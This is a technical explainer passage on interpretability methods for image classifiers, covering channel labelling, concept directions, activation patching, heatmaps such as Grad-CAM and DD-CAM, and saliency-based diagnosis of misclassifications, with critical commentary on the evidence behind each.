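The first probability is how likely a person is to describe these regions with *d*, and the second is how likely a person is to use *d* for any channel. Subtracting the second term penalises descriptions that fit almost everything. MILAN gives this term a weight of 0.2 because the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

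Suppose a channel responds to grass when animals are nearby. People would describe its regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.06. For an arbitrary channel, the probabilities of these descriptions are 0.05 and 0.0001. Without the second term, MILAN would choose "animals". With it, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.97, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

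Two language models estimate the probabilities. They were trained on descriptions of about 20,000 channels and other units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. On a ResNet-152 whose descriptions were not in the training data, MILAN's agreement with people's descriptions was 0.35 and Network Dissection's was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The paper presents these results as a check that the method works on new networks, not as proof that the descriptions are reliable. Some were badly wrong. MILAN mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes, and it left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

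One can also test a label in the opposite direction, by generating images of the named concept and checking whether they activate the channel. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a label *k* as

score = (a(k) − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

where a(k) is the channel's average value on generated images of *k*, and the lowest and highest values are taken over all candidate labels. If images of water give an average of 5, and the averages for other concepts run from 1 to 6, the label "water" scores 0.8. This can expose a label that fits a few selected photographs but not the concept in general. A high score does not show that the channel responds only to water, because another concept may score just as high.

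*LINE* (2026) makes image generation part of the labelling process, in which a language model proposes and revises labels over several rounds. It needs no training of its own, but both the language model and the image generator must cover the relevant concepts. This limits its use for medical and satellite images, for which good generators may not exist.

### Concept directions

A concept may be spread over many channels, none of which responds to it clearly. Concept directions are meant to find such patterns. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the TCAV scores used in Adebayo and colleagues' study, lets a user define a concept through examples after the network has finished training. The user collects images with and without the concept, records a layer's activations *z* for each, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the concept's presence when

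v · z + b > 0

The weights *v* are the concept direction, and *b* is a constant. Users often judge a direction by how accurately this classifier recognises the concept in new images. A TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step along *v* would raise the network's output for a class.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a direction may identify an object accurately while largely representing something else. They fitted directions for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For each object, they then collected images in which this first classifier detected the object although it was absent, and fitted a second direction to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. The second classifier was never trained on images containing the object, but it recognised the object in new images with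 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first.

The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. But the overlap may not be entirely background. A false alarm for "horse" could be a cow, whose legs and coat look much like a horse's.

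In a separate test, replacing the background of each test image with a random one reduced the ordinary directions' accuracy from 83% to 55%, close to chance. The pasted images may look unnatural, which could account for some of this loss. But the accuracy of directions fitted to match the outlines of objects fell only from 63% to 59% on the same images, so the ordinary directions probably relied heavily on backgrounds. Synthetic images for the "car" direction, for example, contained roads and vegetation.

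The directions did contain some information about the intended concepts. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. But if a "horse" direction also represents pasture, a high TCAV score for "horse" cannot show whether the network uses the animal or the pasture.

### Groups of images that often fail

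Channel responses can also help find errors. Barlow, the method that Singla and colleagues used for the ridgebacks, begins with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attack. Synthetic images for such a network are usually easier to recognise than those for an ordinary one. The averages of its 2,048 final channels serve as a list of visual features for each photograph, so nobody has to annotate collars or buckles by hand. The network being investigated can be different from this ResNet-50.

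For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether that network makes an error. It then fits a small decision tree, which divides the images by rules such as "the buckle feature is below 0.36". Two numbers describe each resulting group:

error rate = errors in the group / images in the group

error coverage = errors in the group / all errors for the class

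A useful group has a high error rate and contains a large share of the errors. The table gives four examples that Singla and colleagues found for an ordinary ResNet-50. The feature names are based on what people saw in the visualisations.

| True class | Weak or absent feature | Error rate, whole class | Error rate, group | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64% |
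| Monastery | greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35% |
| Tiger cat | close-up of face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Hog | pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78% |

The figures imply an error rate of only about 12% for the remaining hogs, so the contrast is larger than it first appears. A developer would therefore have good reason to collect more pictures of hogs that are not pink. All four results come from ImageNet's training images, because its validation set has only 50 images per class. Error rates on new images may differ.

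In one study, 14 machine learning practitioners each examined two classes. All of them could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. Some features were difficult because they combined two concepts, such as sky and wires.

Barlow can't find a spurious cue that hasn't yet caused errors. If every duck in the collection is on water, a network can label all of them correctly by recognising water. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore selected features by their contribution to each class:

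importance = average feature value on images given that class × the feature's weight for the class

They calculated this in the attack-resistant network and took the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Crowd workers then judged whether each feature was core, meaning part of the object, or spurious, meaning a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 class-feature pairs, and the majority called the feature spurious in 160 of them. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. When an early version of the question defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's identity, workers counted a dog's limbs as spurious.

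To find out whether other networks relied on these features, Singla and Feizi used the feature's map as a mask and added noise to that part of each image:

altered image = image + σ × (random noise × mask)

With noise at σ = 0.25, the objects remained recognisable. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 4.6% of clean photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, raised the error rate by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise in core regions, such as the bird's head, raised it by at most 4.6 points.

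This test changes the image, so it is stronger evidence than the correlations from Barlow. Noise over a large stretch of water could do more damage just because it covers more of the picture, but the trends were similar when the total amount of noise was about equal. The test does not show which channels in the ordinary ResNet-50 respond to water, because the masks come from the attack-resistant network. The method also cannot easily find cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's apparent gender.

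### Predicting errors from sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. It approximates the activations *h* by

h ≈ b + sum over features of (feature's activation × feature's direction)

Training rewards an accurate approximation and limits how many features can be active at once, in order to separate concepts that share a channel. People can label these features in much the same way as channels, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies its labelling method to both.

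Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, used such features to predict errors in cancer segmentation, where a network outlines a tumour instead of labelling the whole image. They trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a vision transformer, and counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the one drawn by experts. On prostate scans, failed cases activated fewer features than successful ones, and less strongly. For example, a feature that matched tumours was strongly active in one successful case but almost inactive in a failed one, while features for the surrounding anatomy were active in both.

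The team then trained a classifier to predict failures from the features of all six layers. Its F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 57.6 when it used only the two deepest layers. On a second collection of prostate scans not used in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.74. Four measures based on the network's output, such as its confidence, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

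The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its classifier learned from examples of failures and the other measures did not. A fairer test would also train a classifier on the output values. Even so, the result on new scans suggests that internal features can provide a useful warning when the network's confidence does not.

A warning can be useful without identifying a cause. The weak tumour feature might have produced the bad outline, or a blurred scan might have caused both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures which features occur but not their causal relationships. People could not recognise any meaning in some of the most predictive features.

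### From a label to an effect

Even if a channel in the last layer of ResNet-50 does respond to water, its weight for "drake" may be positive, negative or close to zero.

The label may also describe the smaller part of the channel's contribution to the class score. Labelling methods usually examine only the highest values, but average pooling includes all 49 positions in the map. Suppose a channel has a value of 10 at two positions on water and a value of 1 at the other 47, which are on grass. The water adds 0.41 to the channel's average and the grass adds 0.96. A researcher would call this a water channel, although more than two thirds of its contribution comes from grass.

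Other channels may also respond to water, so the network might give the same label without this one. Besides describing units, the MILAN paper deleted those that responded to text. A similar test for the water channel would replace its values on pictures of drakes and measure how much the class score changes.

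## How is a channel's causal effect measured, and what does a heatmap miss?

Researchers measure a channel's effect by changing its values while the network processes an image, then running the later layers on the changed values. An ablation sets the values to a fixed reference, such as zero, and a channel swap replaces them with the channel's values for another version of the image.

### Ablation

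The effect of an ablation is

effect = original class score − class score with the channel at its reference value

In the last layer of ResNet-50, replacing a channel with a reference value lowers the class score by the channel's weight for that class times the difference between the channel's average on the image and the reference value. Suppose a channel that responds to water averages 1.4 on a photograph of a drake and has a weight of 0.5 for "drake". Setting it to zero lowers the score by 0.7. If the channel averages 1.2 over the whole dataset, replacing it with that mean lowers the score by only 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide written mainly for language models, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a network.

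Ablating a channel shows whether the network depends on it for a given image, but not whether it caused an error. If a network mislabels a blurred dog, ablating a channel for fur colour may greatly lower the correct class's score, even though the blur didn't affect that channel.

### Swapping a channel between two versions of an image

A channel swap uses a pair of images, such as a sharp photograph that the network labels correctly and a blurred copy that it gets wrong. The tester runs the network on both images and saves the channel's feature map from one run, then repeats the other run with the saved map in place of the channel's own. The object should be in the same place in both images because the swap copies the map position by position.

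The swap can go in either direction:

- Putting the clean values into the failing run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the correct behaviour.
- Putting the failing values into the clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary. If the error appears, the network could not do without them.

For the first direction, the usual measure is

recovery fraction = (patched score − failing score) / (clean score − failing score)

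where the patched score is the one after the swap. If the correct class scores 12 on the sharp photograph, 7 on the blurred one and 10 after the swap, the channel has recovered 0.6 of the loss. The fraction is negative if the swap makes matters worse, and above 1 if the score rises beyond its clean value. It is unreliable when the clean and failing scores are close together, because the denominator is then near zero.

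A swap can only detect channels whose activations differ between the two versions. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, but not the parts that handle English, since both sentences are in English. Similarly, swapping activations between a sharp and a blurred photograph of a dog can show which channels the blur affected. Finding the channels that carry the effect of a collar requires photographs with and without the collar.

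A late channel can also restore the label even if the error began elsewhere. Its clean values depend on what earlier channels computed from the sharp photograph, so copying them in may bypass a fault many layers earlier.

### Channels that work together

The two directions can give different results when channels interact. Suppose a later filter detects a dog's head from two earlier channels, one for ears and one for muzzles, and the blur has stopped both from activating. The table shows what happens when the tester swaps one earlier channel at a time.

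| What the later filter needs | Clean values into the failing run | Failing values into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and muzzle together | No repair | The error appears |
| Either one | The label is repaired | No error |

If the filter needs both the ear and muzzle channels, restoring only the ears in the failing run has no effect because the muzzle is still missing. A tester who only restored channels one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If either channel is enough, she would reach the same wrong conclusion by only breaking channels one at a time in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. Swapping several channels at once can also reveal such combinations, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

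### Which output to measure

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two scores. If the network calls a blurred ridgeback a vizsla, this is the "ridgeback" score minus the "vizsla" score. The recovery fraction works equally well with this difference.

The difference between the "ridgeback" and "vizsla" scores can also mislead. The "vizsla" score is high on the failing image, so a swap that merely disrupts the network will probably lower it, which looks like recovery. Checking the two scores separately shows whether "ridgeback" rose or "vizsla" fell.

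Probabilities are harder to interpret because the same change in a score can affect them very differently. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a score may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Counting only changed labels is even cruder. If five channels each contribute a fifth of the necessary evidence, none of them repairs the label alone, but once any four are in place, the fifth seems responsible for the whole repair.

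### Estimating swaps from gradients

Testing all 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's final layer one at a time takes 2,048 partial runs of the network. A gradient gives an estimate for every channel at once:

estimated change in score = sum over positions of [gradient × (clean value − failing value)]

The gradient on the failing image can be used to estimate the swap's effect, assuming the score keeps rising at the same rate. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a method of this kind, attribution patching, as a fast approximation for large models. It needs one run on each image and one backward pass.

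In the last layer of ResNet-50 the estimate is exact. The score there is a weighted sum of channel averages, so the gradient at each of the 49 positions is the channel's weight divided by 49, whatever the image. Adding up the positions gives

change in score = weight × (clean average − failing average)

which is precisely the effect of the swap. The recovery fractions of all the channels in this layer therefore add up to 1, and the two directions of swap change the score by the same amount.

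In earlier layers the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a channel adds to the score only the amount by which its value exceeds 2. Its value is 1 on the failing image and 4 on the clean image, so swapping in the clean value raises the score by 2. The gradient on the failing image is zero, because a tiny increase from 1 has no effect, so the estimated change is also zero. The gradient on the clean image is 1, which would give an estimate of 3. It therefore makes sense to use gradients to choose promising channels and then carry out the actual swaps.

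### Two networks with the same heatmap

The formula resembles Grad-CAM's, which also multiplies gradients by channel values. But Grad-CAM adds the channels into one map, which can hide the reason for an error.

Two hypothetical networks, P and Q, each have two channels, A and B, in their last layer. Both networks compute the class score as A − B and predict the class if the score is above 2. Both channels respond at only one location in the image, and for simplicity the networks sum activations across positions instead of averaging them.

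| Image | A | B | Class score | Class activation map at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, either network | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Failing, network P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Failing, network Q | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both maps fall from 4 to 1 in the same place, and Grad-CAM gives the same values here. Someone comparing the heatmaps might conclude that both networks had stopped recognising the object.

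That is true only of P. Restoring A to its clean value of 4 brings P's score back to 4, a recovery fraction of 1, while restoring B changes nothing. In Q, channel A still responds as strongly as before, and the failure comes from B, which now provides evidence against the class. Restoring B repairs Q, and restoring A has no effect. The reverse swaps give consistent results. On the clean image, inserting A's failing value makes P fail, and inserting B's failing value makes Q fail.

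Ablation gives only part of this answer. Setting B to zero repairs Q because the clean value of B happens to be zero. But no ablation repairs P, because removing a channel cannot restore lost evidence. Removing A in Q also lowers the score from 1 to −3, which makes A look very important even though it has nothing to do with the failure.

The distinction affects the fix. A developer may need to train P on images in which A's pattern is faint, but in Q needs to stop B from responding to something in the failing image. A pair of heatmaps, one for channels that raise the score and one for channels that lower it, would separate the two cases. In P the positive map falls from 4 to 1, and in Q it stays at 4 while the negative map grows. But two maps would not identify the channel if several channels with positive weights responded at the same location.

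### Heatmaps that use ablation

Ablation-CAM replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with measured effects. According to Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, the weights come from setting each channel to zero:

weight of channel = (original score − score without the channel) / original score

As in Grad-CAM, the heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps. On the clean image in the example, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0, so its weight is 1 and the map value is 4. On P's failing image the weight of A is again 1 and the map value is 1. On Q's failing image, removing A lowers the score by 4 and removing B raises it by 3, so the weights are 4 and −3. The map value is

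4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7

The numbers now differ between P and Q. But Q's heatmap is stronger at this location than the clean one, even though the class score has fallen. If software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, all three show the same bright spot. The individual weights would show that B counts against the class, but the heatmap doesn't display them.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, separate two kinds of importance. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to a class. For a set of channels,

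necessity = (*p* − probability with the set removed) / *p*

sufficiency = probability with only the set kept / *p*

If *p* is 0.8 and falls to 0.2 without the set and to 0.4 with only the set, the set's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.5. Both measures vary by degree, unlike Kelly and Chockler's definitions for pixels, which depend on whether the label changes. SUNY can intervene on the channels themselves by setting their filters' weights to zero, or it can intervene on the image by using each channel's map as a mask to hide the matching part.

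To divide the credit among channels, SUNY first selects those with the highest individual scores. Like SHAP, it then averages each one's effect over many combinations of the others. This partly accounts for joint effects, but the selection step can discard channels before their joint effects are measured. If two channels carry the same information, removing only one makes little difference, so both have low necessity and may never reach the averaging step.

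The method produces one heatmap for necessity and one for sufficiency. Xuan and colleagues applied it to a VGG16 trained to recognise 200 bird species, which had mistaken a belted kingfisher for a ringed kingfisher. The sufficiency heatmap marked the head and neck, which look similar in the two species, while the necessity heatmap marked the red belly, as it did for real ringed kingfishers. Xuan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the belly. Recolouring the belly in the photograph would test this directly.

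Their second example shows that a heatmap cannot mark something absent from the picture. The network mistook a scarlet tanager, which has black wings, for a summer tanager, which is red all over. The heatmaps marked the head and red body, but Xuan and colleagues noticed that the black wings were not visible from that angle. They could suspect that the missing wings caused the error only because the heatmaps of correctly labelled scarlet tanagers had marked the wings. In this respect the error is like network P's, which came from lost evidence.

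Xuan and colleagues also tested their heatmaps by deleting the marked pixels, and by revealing them in a blurred image. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the channel version of SUNY did better than Grad-CAM on the deletion test, with an average probability of 0.143 compared with 0.180 (lower is better). The two methods were about equal on the revealing test, where SUNY scored 0.696 and Grad-CAM 0.689. The researchers used only images that the networks had labelled correctly, so these figures don't show how well the method explains errors.

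### Searching for a minimal set of channels

Khadka and colleagues take a different approach to clutter in heatmaps with DD-CAM, which looks for a small set of channels that preserves the predicted label when all the others are set to zero. They adapted delta debugging, which programmers use to cut a file that crashes a program down to the few lines responsible.

Suppose a layer has eight channels, and the label depends on channels 2 and 4 together. DD-CAM proceeds as follows:

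1. It splits the channels into two halves and sets each half to zero in turn. Removing 1–4 changes the label, but removing 5–8 does not, so it discards 5–8.
2. It splits the remaining four into pairs. Removing either pair changes the label, so it moves on to single channels and discards channel 1.
3. It repeats the process with channels 2, 3 and 4, and discards channel 3.
4. Removing either 2 or 4 now changes the label, so the search ends.

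The set of channels that DD-CAM finds is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one channel from it changes the label. A smaller set may exist, and this may be one of several possible sets. DD-CAM then weights each channel in the set by how much the score drops when that channel is removed, and combines the channels' maps into a heatmap.

For networks such as ResNet-50, where the final channels' contributions to the scores are added together, DD-CAM saves time by testing each channel only once. Khadka and colleagues say this gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some channels count against the predicted class. Suppose three channels contribute 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, so the lead is 1. Removing either of the first two would reverse the lead, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the first two would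 now be enough alone, but the search doesn't retest them. A second pass would remove one of them.

The example also shows that DD-CAM tends to discard counter-evidence, since removing it helps preserve the label. On a misclassified image, it finds channels that are sufficient for the wrong label but does not search for the evidence that the right label would have needed.

Khadka and colleagues regard zero as a natural reference because it represents the absence of a response. Heimersheim and Nanda are less confident about this. Khadka and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet images by measuring how much the network's confidence fell when they gave it only the parts of each image that the heatmap marked. The table shows the average drop, and lower is better.

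| Networks | DD-CAM | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one linear layer at the end | 13.9% | 15.3% | 19.2% |
| Convolutional, several layers at the end | 16.1% | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| Vision transformers | 8.3% | 78.5% | 56.2% |

The improvement is modest for convolutional networks and very large for transformers. In transformers, DD-CAM removes patch tokens, so it selects locations rather than channels. It took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, compared with a few hundredths of a second for Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both groups of convolutional networks, so measuring a channel's effect directly does not guarantee a better heatmap.

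On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped most with the areas that radiologists had marked. Their intersection over union was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. This score measures agreement with radiologists, not how accurately a heatmap describes the network. If a network relied on a hospital tag, an accurate heatmap would highlight the tag and score low.

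### Causal graphs across layers

The methods above usually examine one layer. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, trace a class score back through several. They start at the last hidden layer and weaken or cut the connections from each unit to the class score. For many images of the class, they record

effect = score after the intervention − original score

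A unit is necessary if cutting its connections significantly lowers the score, and distracting if cutting them significantly raises it. The team then moves back one layer and cuts only the connections that lead to the necessary units. Repeating this produces a graph of the units that support the class. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the graph for the digit 3 included eight units in the second convolutional layer.

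The graph includes a unit if its effect is statistically significant at the 5% level. In a layer of 512 channels, about 26 would meet this threshold by chance if each had a true average effect of zero. As in Penzel and Denzler's test, an effect can also be significant but tiny, so its size is more informative than its significance.

To check that the graphs were stable, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times and varied how much they weakened the connections. Between 98% and 100% of the units appeared every time. At least for the last layer, this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because halving a connection has half the effect of removing it on every image. The average effect and its spread therefore shrink together, and the test result doesn't change.

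A stronger test was to remove the units that the graphs ranked as most important. In four ImageNet networks, removing less than 20% of them sharply reduced accuracy on the class in question, averaged over ten classes. This supports the claim that the network needs these units for the class, but it doesn't show that they are specific to it, since they might be equally important for other classes.

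Ahmad and colleagues also removed distracting filters and report that this corrected some wrong predictions without retraining. But they chose each set of filters because removing it raised one class's score. That alone will tend to raise accuracy on images of that class, while images of other classes may now be mislabeled as belonging to it. A user also doesn't know the correct class of a new image, so can't tell which filters to remove. A fair test would apply one fixed set of removals and measure accuracy on all classes.

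### The order of removal

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) used ablation to test whether channels that emphasise one part of an animal matter more than others. The method first turns each final channel into a picture by sending the channel's values backwards through the network's gradients and adjusting the brightness and contrast at each stage. Training sets these adjustments so that the pictures, weighted by how active each channel is, add up to approximately the original photograph.

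Shu chose one photograph of a Birman cat, outlined the tail by hand and ranked the channels by how much of the energy in each channel's picture lay inside the outline. Shu then set channels to zero in different orders and recorded the probability of "Birman", averaged over all the Birman test images.

| Order of removal | 40% of channels removed | 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Most tail-focused first | 0.84 | 0.61 |
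| Random, average of 50 orders | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Least tail-focused first | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The network is highly redundant, since keeping a random 30% of its channels still gives a probability of 0.83. But the order in which channels are ranked still matters, and a ranking made from one photograph predicts which channels matter on other photographs of the same breed.

Shu concludes that the tail-focused channels have a greater causal influence on the prediction. The ablations support this for the channels as a group, but they don't show that the tail itself influences the prediction. Channels that emphasise the tail may also emphasise the rest of the cat, or may have larger weights for "Birman". Repeating the ablations with channels ranked by their focus on an ear or a patch of background would show whether the tail is special, and editing the tail out of the photographs would show whether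 the network uses it.

A related experiment suggests that cancellation like that in network Q is common in real networks. Shu summed the channel pictures with positive weights for a class, summed those with negative weights, and then combined the two sums. For bird photographs and a ConvNeXt-Base network, 42.5% of the energy in each separate sum lay on the bird, about what an even spread over the image would give. In the combined picture, the share was 72.2%. So the positive and negative channels both depict the whole scene, and much of the background cancels only when they are added together.

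This is weaker evidence about the class score itself because the combined picture uses each channel's weight but not its activity. A nearly inactive channel therefore counts as much as a highly active one with the same weight. The effect also did not appear in the vision transformer that Shu tested.

### Information that is present but unused

Swaps can also produce heatmaps for vision transformers. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) run a transformer on a blank image and insert the internal activations from one patch of a real photograph and its immediate neighbours. They use the resulting class score as the patch's importance, and repeat this for every patch. They take activations only from the first two thirds of the layers, because tokens in later layers contain more information from the rest of the image.

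In a standard large vision transformer, the method's most important point lay on the object in 73% of images, compared with 50% for Grad-CAM. In DINOv2, another transformer, the method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, at 41% compared with 44%. The method measures what each small region can contribute on its own, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture interactions between patches.

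It also assumes that a patch's token mainly describes that patch. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found a case where this is false. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background, which it did without error. They then took pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square, and swapped tokens between the model's runs on the two images, one layer at a time.

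Swapping the token at the rectangle's position changed the count only in the early layers, as one would expect if the network first encodes what is in each patch. The square was the same in both images. Surprisingly, when the researchers copied its token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, but only in the middle layers. By then the square's token carried some information about the other object.

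Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the total count from a single token. The table compares the information the probes could extract with the information the network used.

| Token | Probe accuracy above 90% | Swap changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An object present in both images | Final layers only | Middle layers |
| Class token | Middle layers onwards | Final layers only |

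In the final layers, the object's token contains the count in an easily readable form, but replacing that token doesn't change the answer. The same is true of the class token in the middle layers. A researcher who relied on probes would therefore look for the cause of the answer in the wrong places.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention may still be copying evidence from the object tokens to the class token, so a swapped class token soon receives new evidence from the other tokens. By the final layers, they suggest, the copying is over and only the class token matters. They call this account preliminary.

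The probes' low accuracy in the middle layers doesn't prove that the count was missing from the object tokens. The probes were trained on only about 750 images and could detect only information that a weighted sum can extract. But further swaps suggest that the information was incomplete. When the team copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3.

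Huang and Chang swapped whole tokens, so their results don't identify individual hidden units. But the results do show that it is risky to read a transformer's heatmap as a map of the photograph. If Izadi and colleagues' method inserted the square's token from a middle layer, it might attribute evidence from the rectangle to the square.

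## Which channels are responsible for errors on ordinary, attacked and corrupted images?

ResNet-50 has about 25,000 filters, each of which produces one channel, so researchers can't test every combination to explain a mistake. Instead, they use some measure to pick out likely causes and test those. The available tests depend on the kind of error. An attacked or corrupted image has a clean version, so researchers can compare the channel values of the two. An ordinary photograph that a network mislabels usually has no such version, so researchers have mostly had to switch filters off or adjust their weights.

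### Loss gradients and ordinary mistakes

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, rank filters with a method they call parameter-space saliency. It uses the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each weight in the network, they compute how steeply the loss on one mislabelled image would change if that weight changed slightly. They ignore the direction of the change and average over the weights of each filter:

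saliency of a filter = average over its weights of |∂(loss) / ∂(weight)|

The image must come from outside the training set, because training brings these gradients close to zero on the training images.

Filters in early layers tend to have high saliency on every image. Early layers have fewer filters, and their output affects everything that comes later. To find filters that are unusual for one particular image, the team standardises the values:

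standardised saliency = (saliency on this image − average saliency) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are computed over the whole validation set. Suppose an early filter has a saliency of 0.50 on a photograph, with an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A late filter has a saliency of 0.05 on the same photograph, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Their standardised values are 0.5 and 3, so the late filter ranks higher although its raw saliency is ten times smaller.

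Standardised saliency is higher on average for images the network mislabels, especially in the deeper layers. Levin and colleagues see this as a sign that the salient filters are the ones malfunctioning, but the loss itself causes some of the difference. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is close to 1, nearly all weights have small gradients, however well or badly the filters work.

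Switching filters off gives better evidence. For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 mislabels, the team set the channels of the most salient filters to zero and ran the network again. As controls, they switched off the same number of filters, chosen either at random or from the least salient.

Switching off about 30 of the most salient filters, roughly 0.1% of the total, corrected 12% of the images, and no other number gave a better result. Switching off random filters corrected images at a much slower rate and never did better than switching off the most salient ones in tests of up to 100 filters. Switching off the least salient filters corrected even fewer images, but still some. With 100 filters off, confidence in the wrong label fell by up to 30% for the most salient filters and about 7% for random ones, and did not change for the least salient ones.

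The controls matter because the size of a gradient doesn't show whether setting a channel to zero will help. A channel can have a large gradient because increasing its output would reduce the error, in which case setting it to zero would make the error worse. The comparison shows that the ranking is better than chance at identifying channels that contribute to mistakes.

At least 88% of the images kept a wrong label, so this result doesn't show that these filters explain most mistakes. Confidence in the correct class peaked at about 20 filters, after rising by less than two percentage points, and then declined. Most of the confidence that the wrong label lost therefore went to other incorrect classes. Many errors may have come from lost evidence, like those of the hypothetical network P in the previous section, which no ablation could repair.

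The procedure also can't be used as a repair in practice, because it needs each image's correct label to compute the loss and switches off different filters each time. Levin and colleagues say they are only checking their ranking, not proposing a new way to prune or fine-tune networks.

### Does one correction help similar images?

If the same filters cause many mistakes, adjusting them for one image should correct others. To test this, Levin and colleagues took one mislabelled image at a time and changed the weights of selected filters with a single step of gradient descent. They then checked the image's ten nearest neighbours, the mislabelled images with the most similar saliency values across all filters. The neighbours came from ImageNet-v2, a test set other researchers collected separately.

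Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the original image as often as adjusting the whole network did. It also corrected more of the neighbours than adjusting random or least salient filters did. The result on the neighbours is stronger evidence, because the adjustment did not use them. But the search for neighbours included only mislabelled images, so the experiment could not measure how many correct answers the adjustment made wrong.

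Most of the neighbours involve the same two classes as the original mistake, sometimes with the true and predicted classes swapped. For a confusion between a beagle and a basset hound, the neighbours were pictures taken from a high angle or without the dog's legs, which hid the main difference between the breeds. Such errors may be due more to what the photographs show than to any filter.

The team also traced salient filters back to the image by computing which pixels, if changed, would most raise the saliency of the top ten filters. For a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale", these pixels were on a seal and a boat. Masking these areas changed the probabilities as follows.

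| Version of the photograph | "Killer whale" | "Great white shark" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4% | 4.1% |
| Seal masked | 53.5% | 11.8% |
| Seal and boat masked | 24.2% | 43.9% |
| Larger area masked | 12.9% | 58.7% |

The seal therefore does not fully explain the error. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network associates the combination of sea creatures and man-made structures with killer whales, and many of ImageNet's killer whale pictures do contain similar structures. When they pasted the marked region into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but only by 3.75% on average.

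These edits are good evidence that the seal and boat caused the error in this photograph. The evidence linking the error to the ten filters is weaker. Their saliency fell by 80% as the masks grew, but saliency tends to fall anyway when the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Running the network on the original photograph with the ten channels' values replaced by those from the masked photograph would test the link directly.

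Later research gives reasons to be cautious about repairing a network by changing a few filters. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets, using the same data split for every method. Methods that adjust selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 1.01% of its original value. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network, mostly on chosen or altered images, raised it by 0.17%. No method combined the best repairs with higher accuracy while preserving fairness, resistance to attack and previously correct answers. The methods also worked less well on large networks than on small ones.

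### Swapping attacked channels into clean runs

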